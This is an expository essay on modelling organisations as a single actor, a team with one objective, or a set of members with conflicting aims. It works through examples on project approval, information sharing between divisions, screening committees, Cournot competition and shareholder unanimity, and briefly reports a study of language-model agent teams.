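# Treating an organisation as one actor or one team: the case for each assumption, and what fails when members' own interests are left out

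## Three ways to model an organisation that has many members

The people who make decisions in firms, universities and government departments seldom know the same things or want the same things. Researchers usually simplify this in one of two ways. Under the unitary-actor assumption, they model the organisation as a single decision-maker with coherent preferences. Under the team-theoretic assumption, members hold different information and make different decisions but share one objective. Other researchers reject both simplifications. Those who take the coalition view, which goes back to Richard Cyert and James March in the early 1960s, see the organisation as people and groups who never fully reconcile their conflicting goals. Those who take the incentive view see members as pursuing their own interests under the organisation's rules, and treat the organisation's behaviour as the resulting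 equilibrium.

### One product, two divisions

A manufacturer must decide whether to fund a new product. The firm's profit from the product, in millions of dollars, is the sum of a market number that only the head of sales learns and a plant number that only the head of production learns. Each number is equally likely to be −4, +1 or +6, and the two are independent. The two heads also want different things, because each receives a small bonus that rises and falls with their own division's number alone. The head of sales therefore gains from any product with a positive market number, whatever the plant number is.

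The simplest model has one chooser, who knows both numbers and wants profit. Six of the nine equally likely combinations have a positive sum, and the chooser funds only those six. The average profit per decision is $32/9 million, or about $3.56 million.

Suppose now that the firm has its two heads again, that both care only about its profit, and that the chief executive has time to hear only a yes or no from each. The firm then needs an aggregation structure, meaning a rule that turns members' separate judgements into one organisational decision. Under unanimity, the product goes ahead only if both heads approve. Under polyarchy, it goes ahead if either approves. Their best plan is polyarchy, with each saying yes only at +6, which earns 30/9, or about $3.33 million. This plan goes wrong in only one case, when both numbers are +1. Neither head says yes, so the firm passes up a $2 million profit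 that both wanted. Under unanimity, their best plan is to say yes at +1 or +6, which earns 28/9, or about $3.11 million.

Finally, if each head follows the bonus, each says yes at +1 and at +6 under either rule. Polyarchy now does worse, because a head whose division gains 1 can alone approve a product that costs the other division 4. The average falls to 26/9, about $2.89 million, while unanimity still earns $3.11 million. So polyarchy is the better rule when the two heads share an aim, and unanimity is better when they look after themselves. The sums are small and the numbers are invented, but the reversal requires no unusual behaviour.

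For this decision the three models differ as follows.

| Model | Objectives | Bodies of information | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chooser (unitary actor) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Several choosers with one objective (team) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Several choosers with several objectives | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, a survey of the field, distinguish two obstacles. Coordination problems arise even among people with a common purpose, because talking, reading and thinking take time and energy. Incentive problems arise because people pursue different objectives. In the table's polyarchy case, the drop from 3.56 to 3.33 is a coordination loss and the further drop to 2.89 is an incentive loss. Wolpert, Grana and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Social Organizations as Communication Networks*, similarly divide the economics of organisational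 structure into models of conflicting goals and team theory.

### Utility, risk, private information and equilibrium

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the person picks the option with the highest average utility, which may not be the one with the highest average amount of money. If someone's utility is the square root of the dollars received, a coin toss between $0 and $100 has an average utility of 5, the same as $25 for certain. This person is risk-averse and would give up the toss, which pays $50 on average, for any certain sum above $25. The $25 is called the toss's certainty equivalent. Someone whose utility rises in a straight line with money is risk-neutral and values the toss at $50. The strategy scholars Csaszar and Eklund (2026) note in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* that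 economic models of competition typically give the whole firm a single aim, profit, and often make it risk-neutral as well.

Private information is what one member knows and the others do not, such as the market number in the example. It is harmless if its holder wants to pass it on and can. Suppose the chief executive had time to hear both numbers and promised to fund any product whose reported sum was positive. Two heads who cared about the firm's profit would report truthfully, and the firm would earn the full 3.56. But suppose the market number is +1, the plant number is −4, and the head of sales cares about the bonus. The head of sales then does better by reporting +6, so the product goes ahead, sales gains 1 and the firm loses 3. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes this difficulty in a firm made of separate subunits under one head, where a manager may gain by lying to the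 centre even when each manager receives their own subunit's profit.

An equilibrium (in game theory, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each person, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. It need not be good for anyone. The bonus-seeking heads under polyarchy are in equilibrium because neither can raise their bonus by voting differently, yet the firm still funds products that lose $3 million.

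Groves models the same organisation as a team and as a game, and the two models need differ only in their payoff functions. Both include a list of decision-makers, the possible states of the world with their probabilities, and a set of strategies for each person. A strategy covers what to observe, what to tell the others and what to decide. The team has one payoff function, which represents the preferences of the organisation's head, while in the game each employee has a separate payoff function, which the pay rules determine.

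### Why a team is not a unitary actor

The word "team" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In their 1972 book, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2011) lists this definition alongside looser ones, including Bengt Holmström's, which is roughly a group whose productive inputs are related. A sales force on commission meets Holmström's definition but may well not meet Marschak and Radner's. Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry on the theory, adds common beliefs to common interests, so that members who saw the same evidence would also agree on the odds. Marschak (1955) had introduced the team in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as a first step towards a science of organisation, calling it "a particularly simple form of organization".

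Simple as it is, it does not reduce to one person. Garicano and Prat give the standard formulation. The world is in some state *x*. Member *i* sees only a signal *η<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), and then acts according to a decision rule *δ<sub>i</sub>*, which assigns an action to each signal. The team's expected payoff is

$$\Omega(\eta,\delta)=E\big[\,\omega\big(x,\ \delta_1(\eta_1(x)),\ \dots,\ \delta_n(\eta_n(x))\big)\big]$$

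In the example, *x* is the pair of numbers, the signal of the head of sales is the market number, and the decision rule lists the numbers at which that head says yes. The payoff *ω* is the firm's profit if the product goes ahead and zero otherwise. It has no subscript because everyone has the same objective. The subscripted signals together make up the information structure, which describes who knows what when each decision is made.

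If every member could tell every other member everything, at no cost and before anyone acted, they would all have the same information, and the team would behave exactly like a single well-informed decision-maker. Members of a real organisation cannot do this. Garicano and Prat treat it as implicit in the theory that people have different information because they cannot fully communicate. In the example, this limit costs the firm 2/9 of a million dollars per decision, even though no member is selfish. A researcher who models the team as a unitary actor leaves out that loss.

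Radner places team theory between game theory and the study of how one person decides under uncertainty. Garicano and Prat describe it both as an extension of one person's choice to several people and as the special case of a game in which all players have the same payoff. A team's best plan is therefore always an equilibrium, because if one member could improve on it alone, it would not be the best. But a team can also be in equilibrium with a bad plan, so someone still has to find the best one. For example, if funding requires unanimity, two heads who always say no are in equilibrium, since neither can change the outcome by switching to yes alone, and they never fund anything.

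### Three things "valid" can mean

Whether it is valid to treat an organisation as one actor or one team depends on what "valid" means. Much of the argument between the schools comes from people using the word in different senses.

Treating an organisation as one actor or one team can mean that the assumption is literally true. In that sense, the unitary-actor assumption is false for any organisation with more than one decision-maker. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes Cyert and March: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". The team-theoretic assumption is more likely to be literally true, since several people can want the same thing, but each member's pay, career and loyalties are evidence of whether they do.

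It can also mean that the assumption yields accurate predictions. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, held that the only proper test of a theory is whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose at hand. To predict how a permanent rise in the federal cigarette tax would affect retail prices, Friedman was content to treat the cigarette companies as if they were in perfect competition and made an identical product. The same assumption would have misled anyone predicting how those companies would react to price control during the Second World War. Their costs must have risen, so perfect competitors would have cut output at the controlled price. The companies largely kept to the maximum prices and produced substantially more, which Friedman attributed to each firm's desire to protect its market share and brand. The example concerns competition between firms,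 not conflict inside them, but an assumption about an organisation's members can likewise be good enough for one question and not for another about the same organisation.

The remaining sense is that one person, with some utility function, would have made the same choices as the organisation. Csaszar and Eklund use the word in this way when they argue that a researcher can validly give an organisation a utility function, provided the researcher chooses the function carefully. They derive this "organisational utility function" from the members' own utilities and the aggregation structure.

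The product decision shows how far this sense can be from literal truth. Under polyarchy, the bonus-seeking heads fund every product except the one on which both numbers are −4, for a loss of 8. One person who knew both numbers and would accept a loss of 3 but not a loss of 8 would make the same choices, though nobody in the firm has that preference. Oddly, the heads who share an objective are harder to represent as one person. They fund a product with numbers −4 and +6 but reject one with +1 and +1, although each is worth 2 to the firm. A single person who cared only about profit and judged consistently would not do that, but one who judged inconsistently might. Csaszar and Eklund allow for this by adding a random error to utility, so that the person representing the organisation approves a project of a given value with some probability. The team funds products worth 2 in two cases out of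 three, and an inconsistent individual could match that rate.

A utility function that represents an organisation's past choices may also fail to predict new ones. If the firm with the bonus-seeking heads changes its rule from polyarchy to unanimity, it stops funding products that lose 3, so modelling it as one person who tolerates such losses no longer predicts its choices well. The researcher has to work out a new utility function for the new rule, which requires knowing what the members want and how they vote.

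### The question in dispute

The strategy literature mostly takes for granted that a firm is a single chooser. Scholars write that a firm "seeks" or "decides", and models of organisational search represent it as one explorer looking for high ground on a rugged landscape. Csaszar and Eklund ask how an organisation's utility function emerges from its members' preferences and its aggregation structure. They write that this question concerns "the validity of the unitary actor assumption", on which much of strategy research relies. They defend the assumption in the representational sense. They concede that it is literally false and leave open whether the profit-maximising, risk-neutral firm of the usual models predicts well.

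Since a 1986 paper by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, a line of research has looked inside the organisation to study how it screens projects. Its basic tool is the screening function, the probability that a person or an organisation approves a project, given the project's true value. People sometimes reject good projects (errors of omission) and sometimes accept bad ones (errors of commission), and the balance between the two depends on how the organisation combines its members' judgments. If each of two members independently has a 50% chance of approving a project, it passes 25% of the time when both must approve (unanimity) and 75% of the time when one approval is enough (polyarchy). This approach improves on treating the organisation as a single chooser, but Csaszar and Eklund point out that the screening literature has generally avoided incentives and conflict and has kept to the team-theoretic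 assumption.

The omission matters because motives affect the probabilities used in the calculation. In the product example, a head of sales who cares about the firm's profit approves one product in three under polyarchy, while one who cares about the bonus approves two in three. On the same facts and under the same rule, the firm funds five of the nine combinations if both heads care about profit and eight if both care about the bonus.

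## The case for assuming a team with one shared objective

If motives can change which products a firm funds, a model that gives every member the same motive needs a defence. The usual defence is that organisations lose money even when all their members want the same thing, and that holding the objective fixed lets a researcher measure this loss separately. In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner looked for the best ways to provide information and distribute it among people with common interests and beliefs. They pointed towards a fuller theory of organisation only in an epilogue.

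Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied how a central manager should divide a scarce resource among several enterprises. They warned at the outset that they would not ask what incentives would lead managers to follow the best rules or report accurately. They suggested imagining the managers as computers, linked by channels of limited capacity, that a systems engineer programs to get the most output from the whole system. Because the computers have no interests of their own, any shortfall from what a fully informed planner could achieve must come from the limits on communication and computation.

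The team model is also useful to someone who doubts that any two managers want the same thing. Take an organisation and write down what each member will know at the moment of acting. Selfish members choose from the same decision rules as team members, because a rule can depend only on what its user knows. The best team plan is the best of all the possible combinations of rules, so selfish members may match it but can never beat it. In the product example, an observer might blame selfishness for everything the firm loses when bonus-seeking heads vote under polyarchy, but a third of that loss would remain if neither head had a selfish thought. (The best team plan is not a fixed ceiling, though, if motives change what people bother to find out.)

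### Finding a team's best plan

Garicano and Prat describe how researchers usually work with a team's expected payoff, Ω(*η*, *δ*). The researcher fixes the information structure *η*, finds the decision rules *δ* that give the highest expected payoff, and records that payoff:

$$\hat\Omega(\eta)=\max_{\delta}\ \Omega(\eta,\delta)$$

The researcher can repeat this for another information structure to see which is worth more. If their running costs differ, the researcher subtracts each structure's cost before comparing them.

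When a team shares one objective, better information never lowers its best expected payoff, since a member who learns something new can always ignore it and act as before. In other games, a player who becomes better informed can end up worse off, because the others may change their behaviour in response.

Searching through every combination of rules takes a lot of work, so it helps to check one member at a time. A plan is person-by-person optimal, in Marschak and Radner's phrase, if no member could raise the team's expected payoff by changing only their own rule. In a team, this is the same as being an equilibrium. The best plan therefore passes the test, but so do some bad ones, such as the plan in which the two heads always say no under unanimity.

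Radner's 1962 paper *Team Decision Problems* established when the test is enough. As Garicano and Prat state the condition, the payoff must be concave and differentiable in the members' actions. A concave payoff is shaped like a hill with a single peak, and a differentiable one has no creases. On such a hill, a climber who cannot gain height by stepping north, south, east or west has reached the top. Yes-or-no votes do not form a smooth hill, so the two heads can pass the test without reaching the best outcome.

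If a team's payoff has a kink, the team can be stuck at a poor outcome that no member can improve alone, even when the payoff is concave. Suppose two workers each set a machine to a speed between 0 and 1, and output equals the slower of the two speeds. This payoff is concave, with a kink where the two speeds are equal. If both machines are at 0, neither worker can raise output alone, although together they could raise it to 1.

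The mathematics is easiest when all the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the cost is quadratic, meaning that it depends on squares and products of the variables. Radner showed that at least one best plan is then linear, so that each member's action is a sum of fixed multiples of the things they observe, plus a constant. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts this result with John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans's proof that the general team problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every such problem without its running time growing impractically fast as the problems get larger.

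Saldi (2023), in *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces*, attributes the difficulty to information being spread among the members. Standard methods for a single decision-maker, such as dynamic programming, do not carry over directly when members cannot share what they know. In a well-known counterexample by Hans Witsenhausen, one member's action affects what the next member sees, and linear rules are no longer best even when the random quantities follow bell curves and the cost is quadratic. If the members have some information in common, the researcher can imagine a coordinator who sees only that information and gives each member a rule for using the private part. The team can then be treated as a single decision-maker who chooses rules instead of actions.

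A shared objective does not make the best plan easy to find, even for a researcher with a complete description of the organisation. Team theory nevertheless assumes that members follow the best plan. *Team theory, garbage cans and real organizations* (Gibbons, 2003) treats the theory as the opposite of the "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and people come together more or less by chance.

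### Two divisions and one joint loss

A small example shows what scattered information costs. Two divisions of a firm sell versions of the same product in different markets. Division 1 chooses a design *a*<sub>1</sub>, and the design that would suit its own market best is *t*<sub>1</sub>. Division 2 chooses *a*<sub>2</sub>, and its market would prefer *t*<sub>2</sub>. The firm also saves money if the two designs are alike. Everyone wants to minimise the average of the joint loss

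$$L=(a_1-t_1)^2+(a_2-t_2)^2+(a_1-a_2)^2$$

The first two terms are the cost of fitting the local markets badly, and the last is the cost of a mismatch between the divisions. The local conditions *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so each one's square averages 1.

Suppose first that head office picks both designs without knowing either condition. It can only choose two fixed numbers, and the expected loss is

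$$E[L]=a_1^2+a_2^2+(a_1-a_2)^2+2$$

The best it can do is to set both designs to 0, for an expected loss of 2.

Now let each division choose for itself, knowing only its own condition. Division 1 sees *t*<sub>1</sub> and minimises (*a*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>)² plus the expected value of (*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>)². Setting the derivative to zero, and doing the same for division 2, gives

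$$2a_1=t_1+E[a_2],\qquad 2a_2=t_2+E[a_1]$$

Since the conditions are independent, division 1 cannot use *t*<sub>1</sub> to predict *a*<sub>2</sub> and must rely on its overall average. Averaging both equations gives 2*E*[*a*<sub>1</sub>] = *E*[*a*<sub>2</sub>] and 2*E*[*a*<sub>2</sub>] = *E*[*a*<sub>1</sub>], so both averages must be 0. Each division therefore sets *a* = *t*/2. Because the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, this person-by-person solution is also the team's best plan. The two local terms average 1/4 each and the mismatch averages 1/2, for a total of 1.

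Finally, suppose that the divisions share everything they know. The same derivatives now give 2*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub> = *t*<sub>1</sub> and 2*a*<sub>2</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub> = *t*<sub>2</sub>, with the solution

$$a_1=\frac{2t_1+t_2}{3},\qquad a_2=\frac{t_1+2t_2}{3}$$

Each of the three gaps in the loss then has size |*t*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>2</sub>|/3, so the loss is (*t*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>2</sub>)²/3. The average of (*t*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>2</sub>)² is 2, so the expected loss is 2/3.

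Letting the divisions decide thus halves the loss, and pooling their knowledge saves a further 1/3. If the meetings needed to pool it cost more than 1/3 per decision, the firm should not hold them. The divisions also have to compromise on their designs. If each gave its market the perfect design, *a* = *t*, the loss from mismatch alone would be 2, and the firm would do no better than with a head office that knows nothing.

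If division 1 tells division 2 its condition and hears nothing back, the best plan is *a*<sub>1</sub> = 2*t*<sub>1</sub>/3 and *a*<sub>2</sub> = *t*<sub>1</sub>/3 + *t*<sub>2</sub>/2. The expected loss is 5/6, halfway between the loss with no communication (1) and the loss with full communication (2/3). Division 1 has learned nothing, yet it should respond more strongly to its own market than it would without communication (two-thirds of *t*<sub>1</sub> instead of half), because it can count on division 2 to adjust to *t*<sub>1</sub> as well. This depends on division 1 reporting truthfully, which it might not do if it cared mainly about its own market.

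The value of sharing information depends on how much the firm needs the designs to match. If the mismatch term has weight *k*, the same steps give expected losses of 2 for the uninformed head office, 2*k*/(1 + *k*) for divisions that know only their own conditions, and 2*k*/(1 + 2*k*) when the divisions share everything they know.

| Weight on mismatch (*k*) | Uninformed head office | Each division knows its own condition | All information shared |
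|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.60 | 0.89 |

When matching matters little, the divisions hardly need to talk. But at *k* = 4, talking saves 0.71, more than the 0.40 the firm gains by letting the divisions decide.

Groves and Radner use a general theorem for quadratic team problems, under which linear equations like those above determine a unique best plan. The theorem also implies that the average decision is the same under every information structure. In the example, the average design is 0 whether head office decides blindly, the divisions decide separately or they share all their information. A researcher who looked only at average designs could not tell these three firms apart, so treating the firm as one actor would do no harm for that purpose. The firms differ in how their designs respond to market changes. A single informed chooser would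 move division 1's design by two-thirds of any change in its own market and by one-third of any change in the other. In a team whose members cannot talk, division 1's design moves by half of any change in its own market and does not respond to the other.

### Prices, divisions and hierarchies

Groves and Radner applied this method to the old question of how well prices can carry information in a planned economy. In their model, a resource manager knows the total supply of a resource, and each enterprise manager knows the production conditions of one enterprise. The resource manager announces a price, and each enterprise manager replies with the amount that would maximise the enterprise's profit at that price. Everyone must then decide without further rounds of adjustment.

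This single exchange earns as much as an arrangement in which the enterprises send the resource manager everything they know, because each enterprise's demand already contains all the manager needs to divide the supply. It earns less than complete communication, in which every manager knows everything, but the shortfall stays below a fixed bound however many enterprises there are. The value of the exchange grows at least in proportion to their number, so with enough enterprises the shortfall becomes a negligible share of that value. These results assume quadratic production functions, though Groves had corresponding approximations for other cases.

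The decisions by enterprise managers that best serve the shared objective do not maximise their enterprises' profits at any single common price. A manager who cared about the enterprise's profit would therefore have a reason to depart from the plan. To remove that reason, Groves had to design special profit formulas, with prices that vary with the quantity delivered.

Garicano and Prat review other questions that economists have answered by assuming a shared objective. In 1980, Jacques Crémer asked how a firm should group its units into divisions. In his model, units in the same division can adjust transfers between them after learning their costs, but transfers between divisions must be fixed beforehand. The best grouping makes transfers between divisions vary as little as possible. In 1991, John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom added managers with limited time. They found that a firm should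 hire few managers if managers are either very poor or very good at their work, and more if their ability is in between. Very poor managers are not worth their wages, and a few very good ones can make all the available savings.

Team models can also guide hiring. Prat showed in 2002 that a firm should prefer people who see the world similarly when their actions are complements, meaning that an increase in one person's action makes an increase in another's more valuable. When actions are substitutes, a mixture of perspectives is better. Garicano and Prat contrast armies, which typically send all their members to the same schools, with innovative businesses that prize a varied workforce. This explanation does not rely on anyone being disloyal or hard to motivate, and it would be difficult to get the same result from a model concerned only with incentives.

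Garicano and Prat see the generality of team theory as both its strength and its weakness. It can represent almost any arrangement, including "management by exception", in which people act separately until one of them sees something abnormal and calls everyone together. But the theory gives only the benefit of an information structure, so the researcher has to establish the structure's cost and feasibility from outside the theory.

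Since the 1990s a smaller group of economists has modelled the costs directly. Radner, and separately Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont, started from the time it takes to process information. Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies (2000) starts from the cost of learning. Production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, so few people have to learn to solve the rare ones. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) studied the specialised vocabularies that organisations develop, which make communication quicker within a unit but harder between units that do not share them. In all these models people are willing to help one another, and the cost of doing so shapes how the organisation is structured.

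### Reviewers who make mistakes

The team assumption also underlies research on project screening. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how the arrangement of an organisation's decision-makers affects which of their errors go uncorrected.

Let *f*(*x*) be one reviewer's screening function, where *x* is the project's true value. If two reviewers have the same screening function and make their errors independently, the organisation's screening functions are

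$$F_{\text{unanimity}}(x)=f(x)^2,\qquad F_{\text{polyarchy}}(x)=1-\big(1-f(x)\big)^2$$

Under unanimity the project needs both reviewers' approval, so their probabilities of approval multiply. Under polyarchy it is rejected only if both reviewers reject it, so their probabilities of rejection multiply.

Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The table shows the results under these rules and two others.

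| Decision rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Two reviewers, unanimity | 64% | 9% |
| Two reviewers, polyarchy | 96% | 51% |
| Three reviewers, majority | 90% | 22% |
| Two pairs, either pair can approve if unanimous | 87% | 17% |

Unanimity rejects most of the bad projects but also more than a third of the good ones, while polyarchy accepts nearly all the good projects and half of the bad ones.

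The choice between polyarchy and unanimity matters only when the reviewers disagree, since polyarchy then funds the project and unanimity does not. Polyarchy is therefore better exactly when the projects that split the reviewers are, on average, worth funding. In this case, the reviewers split on 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, unanimity is better when the gain from a good project equals the loss from a bad one, and polyarchy is better when the gain is twice the loss. A bank making ordinary loans and an investor looking for one spectacular success might sensibly use different rules, even though everyone in each organisation wants the same thing.

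A single reviewer's chance of accepting any project is exactly halfway between the chances under the two rules, because *f*² and 1 − (1 − *f*)² average to *f*. So if the second review costs nothing, one of the two rules must beat a single reviewer, unless they are equally good. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weighed the gain from more evaluation against its cost, and worked out the best size for each kind of organisation and the best level of consensus for committees. In the table, a committee of three that decides by majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer does.

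Csaszar and Eklund describe how later researchers extended the model and moved the discussion towards organisation design. Thorbjørn Knudsen and Daniel Levinthal (2007) put fallible reviewers into a model of a firm searching a rugged landscape for better positions. If reviewers accept only improvements, the firm can get stuck on a minor peak, but some mistakes let it leave that peak and find a higher one. Michael Christensen and Knudsen (2010) studied structures between unanimity and polyarchy. The two pairs in the table are a simple case, and with more reviewers an organisation can reduce both errors much further. Felipe Csaszar tested the model's predictions on mutual funds' stock picks in 2012, and in 2013 he mapped which structures offer the best available trade-off between the two errors.

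All these calculations assume that the reviewers judge independently. If two reviewers always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing under either rule. The standard calculations also assume that each person's screening function stays the same when the rule changes. This is a stronger assumption than a shared objective, because the two heads in the product example voted in the firm's interest and were still stricter under polyarchy than under unanimity.

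### Team models in 2026

Economists still build on Marschak and Radner's framework. Libgober (2026), in *Organization Design for Complex Worlds*, uses it to ask how large an organisation's teams should be when related tasks call for very different actions. One of his examples is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Its leaders had to coordinate work on plutonium with work on assembling the bomb, but there were limits on what they could tell each team.

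In Libgober's model, each worker tries to match a local condition, much as the two divisions did, and headquarters tries to predict what each team will do. Larger teams give headquarters fewer teams to follow, but make it harder for workers to adapt to their own conditions. Headquarters has limited attention and focuses it on the patterns that account for most of the variation across the organisation.

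If every condition becomes more variable in the same proportion, the best team size stays the same, because the costs of adapting and coordinating rise together. If the extra variation is in patterns that headquarters already follows, smaller teams become better, because headquarters' attention reduces the effect on coordination, whereas extra variation elsewhere favours larger teams. By the same reasoning, a new technology such as AI favours smaller teams if it increases how much headquarters can attend to, but can favour larger ones if it simplifies the workers' environment. Libgober derives these predictions without assuming that any worker has a private aim.

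Designers of software agents can impose a common objective instead of assuming one. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which language-model agents receive a single team payoff that depends only on the final decision. They took problems from legal, financial, medical and software sources. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that together support the right answer but no longer do so if any one is removed. One problem is to work out the payroll tax on a set of payments, and one of the facts is that a worker named George received $5,012.

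Park and colleagues then compared three arrangements. In the first, a single model received all the facts and decided. In the second, each participant received one fact, and a coordinator questioned them one at a time before deciding. In the third, the participants first had to find their facts in source documents. Across eight language models and 12 sources, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell by a further 19.9 points when the participants had to find the facts themselves.

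This is good evidence that a common payoff does not remove the loss from scattered information. The size of that loss is harder to interpret, because moving from one model to a team changes how the final decision is made as well as who holds the facts, and each gap combines several such changes. The agents also fall short of the ideal team in ways unrelated to limits on communication. On the tax problems, Park and colleagues got better decisions by withholding the messages of participants who had documents but none of the necessary facts. In theory those messages should have done no harm, because their recipients could have ignored them. Since every agent was given the same payoff, the experiment provides no evidence about how much a firm loses to conflicting aims, or whether its employees share an objective.

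Some of the loss came from poor questions. On the financial problems, a coordinator who chose whom to question did worse than a simple rota, and the gap widened when one participant held nearly all the facts. Asking broader questions reduced the gap. Park and colleagues also trained the agents, rewarding only the quality of the final decision. The agents' decisions improved, and the coordinator learned a short routine for collecting everyone's information. In teams without a coordinator, training led more participants to speak up, which brought out more of the necessary facts on one set of financial problems but not on another set held out from training.

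## The case for treating the firm as a single decision-maker

In team theory, an organisation's members share one aim but are still separate people. Most research on competition between firms goes further and treats each firm as a single decision-maker. Csaszar and Eklund trace this practice to Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of rival producers. They find it in every model in the standard introductions to industrial organisation (the economics of how firms compete), except the models of how an owner should motivate a manager.

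In a simple version of Cournot's model, two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit, and the price in dollars is 100 minus their total output. If the firms produce *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, the first firm's profit is

$$(90-q_1-q_2)\,q_1$$

which is highest when *q*<sub>1</sub> = (90 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)/2. The second firm faces the same problem, so in equilibrium each produces 30 units. The price is $40 and each firm earns $900. The calculation needs one equation per firm and no information about who sets output or what those people want.

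Strategy scholars mostly treat the firm as a single decision-maker too. Those who study positioning examine which position a firm should take in its industry, such as having the lowest costs or a distinctive product. In the resource-based view, lasting profits come from resources that rivals cannot easily copy, and the firm owns these resources and decides how to use them. In Daniel Levinthal's 1997 model of search on a rugged landscape, a firm is a list of policies, and the value of each policy depends on some of the others. The firm tries changes and keeps those that improve its performance. As the policies become more interdependent, firms get much worse at finding better positions on the landscape, according to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*. The model leaves out any dispute within the firm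 over which policy to change.

In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) describes the firm in economics textbooks as a "unitary rational actor". Economists used to call this actor "the entrepreneur". Winter thinks the term faded as the theory became more mathematical, and that the mathematics further hid the question of how a firm comes to maximise profit.

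The best-known discussion of the assumption is about governments. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. He first treated each government as one rational actor and looked for the aim its moves would serve. He then treated the moves as the output of large organisations following their routines, and finally as the result of bargaining among officials. Soviet crews built missile sites in Cuba without camouflaging them, which is puzzling if a single actor was trying to keep the missiles secret. It makes more sense if the crews were following their routine from home, where they had no need to hide the sites.

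### Why owners with different tastes may agree

One defence of the assumption is that owners who want to spend their money at different times need not disagree about what the firm should do. Suppose a firm can invest $100 now and receive $121 in a year, when the interest rate is 10%. The $121 is worth $110 today, so the investment makes the owners $10 richer. A retired shareholder who wants to spend now and a younger one who is saving should both support it, because the retired one can sell some shares or borrow to get cash now.

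Economists call this the Fisher separation theorem. Azar and Ribeiro (2022), in *Estimating Oligopoly with Shareholder Voting Models*, give its conditions as perfect competition and complete markets. Markets are complete if, for every possible future circumstance, people can buy and sell a claim that pays $1 only in that circumstance. Suppose next year will bring either a boom or a slump. A claim to $1 in a boom costs $0.40 today, and a claim to $1 in a slump costs $0.50. The firm must choose between two plans.

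| Plan | Payment per share in a boom | Payment per share in a slump | Value per share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom plan | $200 | $0 | $80 |
| Slump plan | $0 | $150 | $75 |

Even an owner who fears losing a job in a slump does better under the boom plan. The owner can sell the claim to $200 for $80 and use the money to buy claims to $160 in a slump, more than the $150 from the slump plan. Every owner therefore prefers the plan with the higher market value, whatever their job prospects or attitude to risk.

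No real market is complete, but the result also holds under a weaker condition called spanning, which Steinar Ekern and Robert Wilson introduced in 1974. Spanning means that investors can reproduce the payments from any plan open to the firm by combining securities they can already trade. Every plan then has a market price, even if people cannot insure against risks unrelated to the firm. In *Shareholder Unanimity*, a survey of fifty years of this research, Zierhut and Hara (2025) prove that if spanning holds and the firm chooses the plan with the highest market value, no shareholder will want a different plan once trading has finished.

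Owners will agree before they trade only if the firm is also too small to affect prices. Suppose the firm in the example is so large that its choice of the boom plan moves the price of a boom dollar to $0.38 and the price of a slump dollar to $0.52. A share is then worth $76, still more than the $75 it would be worth under the slump plan. But $76 now buys only $146 in a slump, so the worried owner prefers the slump plan, which provides $150. An owner who wants money in a boom still prefers the boom plan. Zierhut and Hara complain that much of the early literature overlooked this effect and treated it as obvious that a higher market value makes every owner better off.

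Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, showed that shareholders will want their firm to maximise its market value if each firm is negligible relative to the economy, with or without spanning. Zierhut and Hara read this result more narrowly, noting that it relies on strong extra assumptions, including that each production plan leads to only one equilibrium. Hart also conceded that, without spanning, owners who agree on the goal may disagree about which plan achieves it, because they have to guess some of the prices.

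These theorems can show that a firm's owners have one aim, but not that the people who run the firm pursue it. Zierhut and Hara explicitly assume that managers know no more than shareholders and act on their behalf. In the product example, the heads of sales and production would still vote for their bonuses even if the shareholders unanimously wanted profit.

### When owners disagree

If nobody can trade separate claims on a boom and a slump, the market may put no price on plans the firm has not chosen. Hart and Grossman (1979), in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies*, point out that profit maximisation is then not well defined, because no single index combines profits in different circumstances. They proposed that the firm should instead maximise the sum of its owners' private valuations, weighted by their shares before trading. Jacques Drèze had proposed a similar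 rule in 1974, using their shares after trading.

Suppose two partners own one share each and cannot trade their shares, so that the two rules coincide. The boom plan is worth $120 to the first partner and $40 to the second, and the slump plan is worth $45 to the first and $105 to the second. The boom plan has the higher total, $160 against $150, and if the first partner pays the second $70, both are better off than under the slump plan. The firm now has one objective, but the objective depends on who owns the firm. If the second partner held two of three shares, at the same values per share, the slump plan would have the higher total, $255 against $200.

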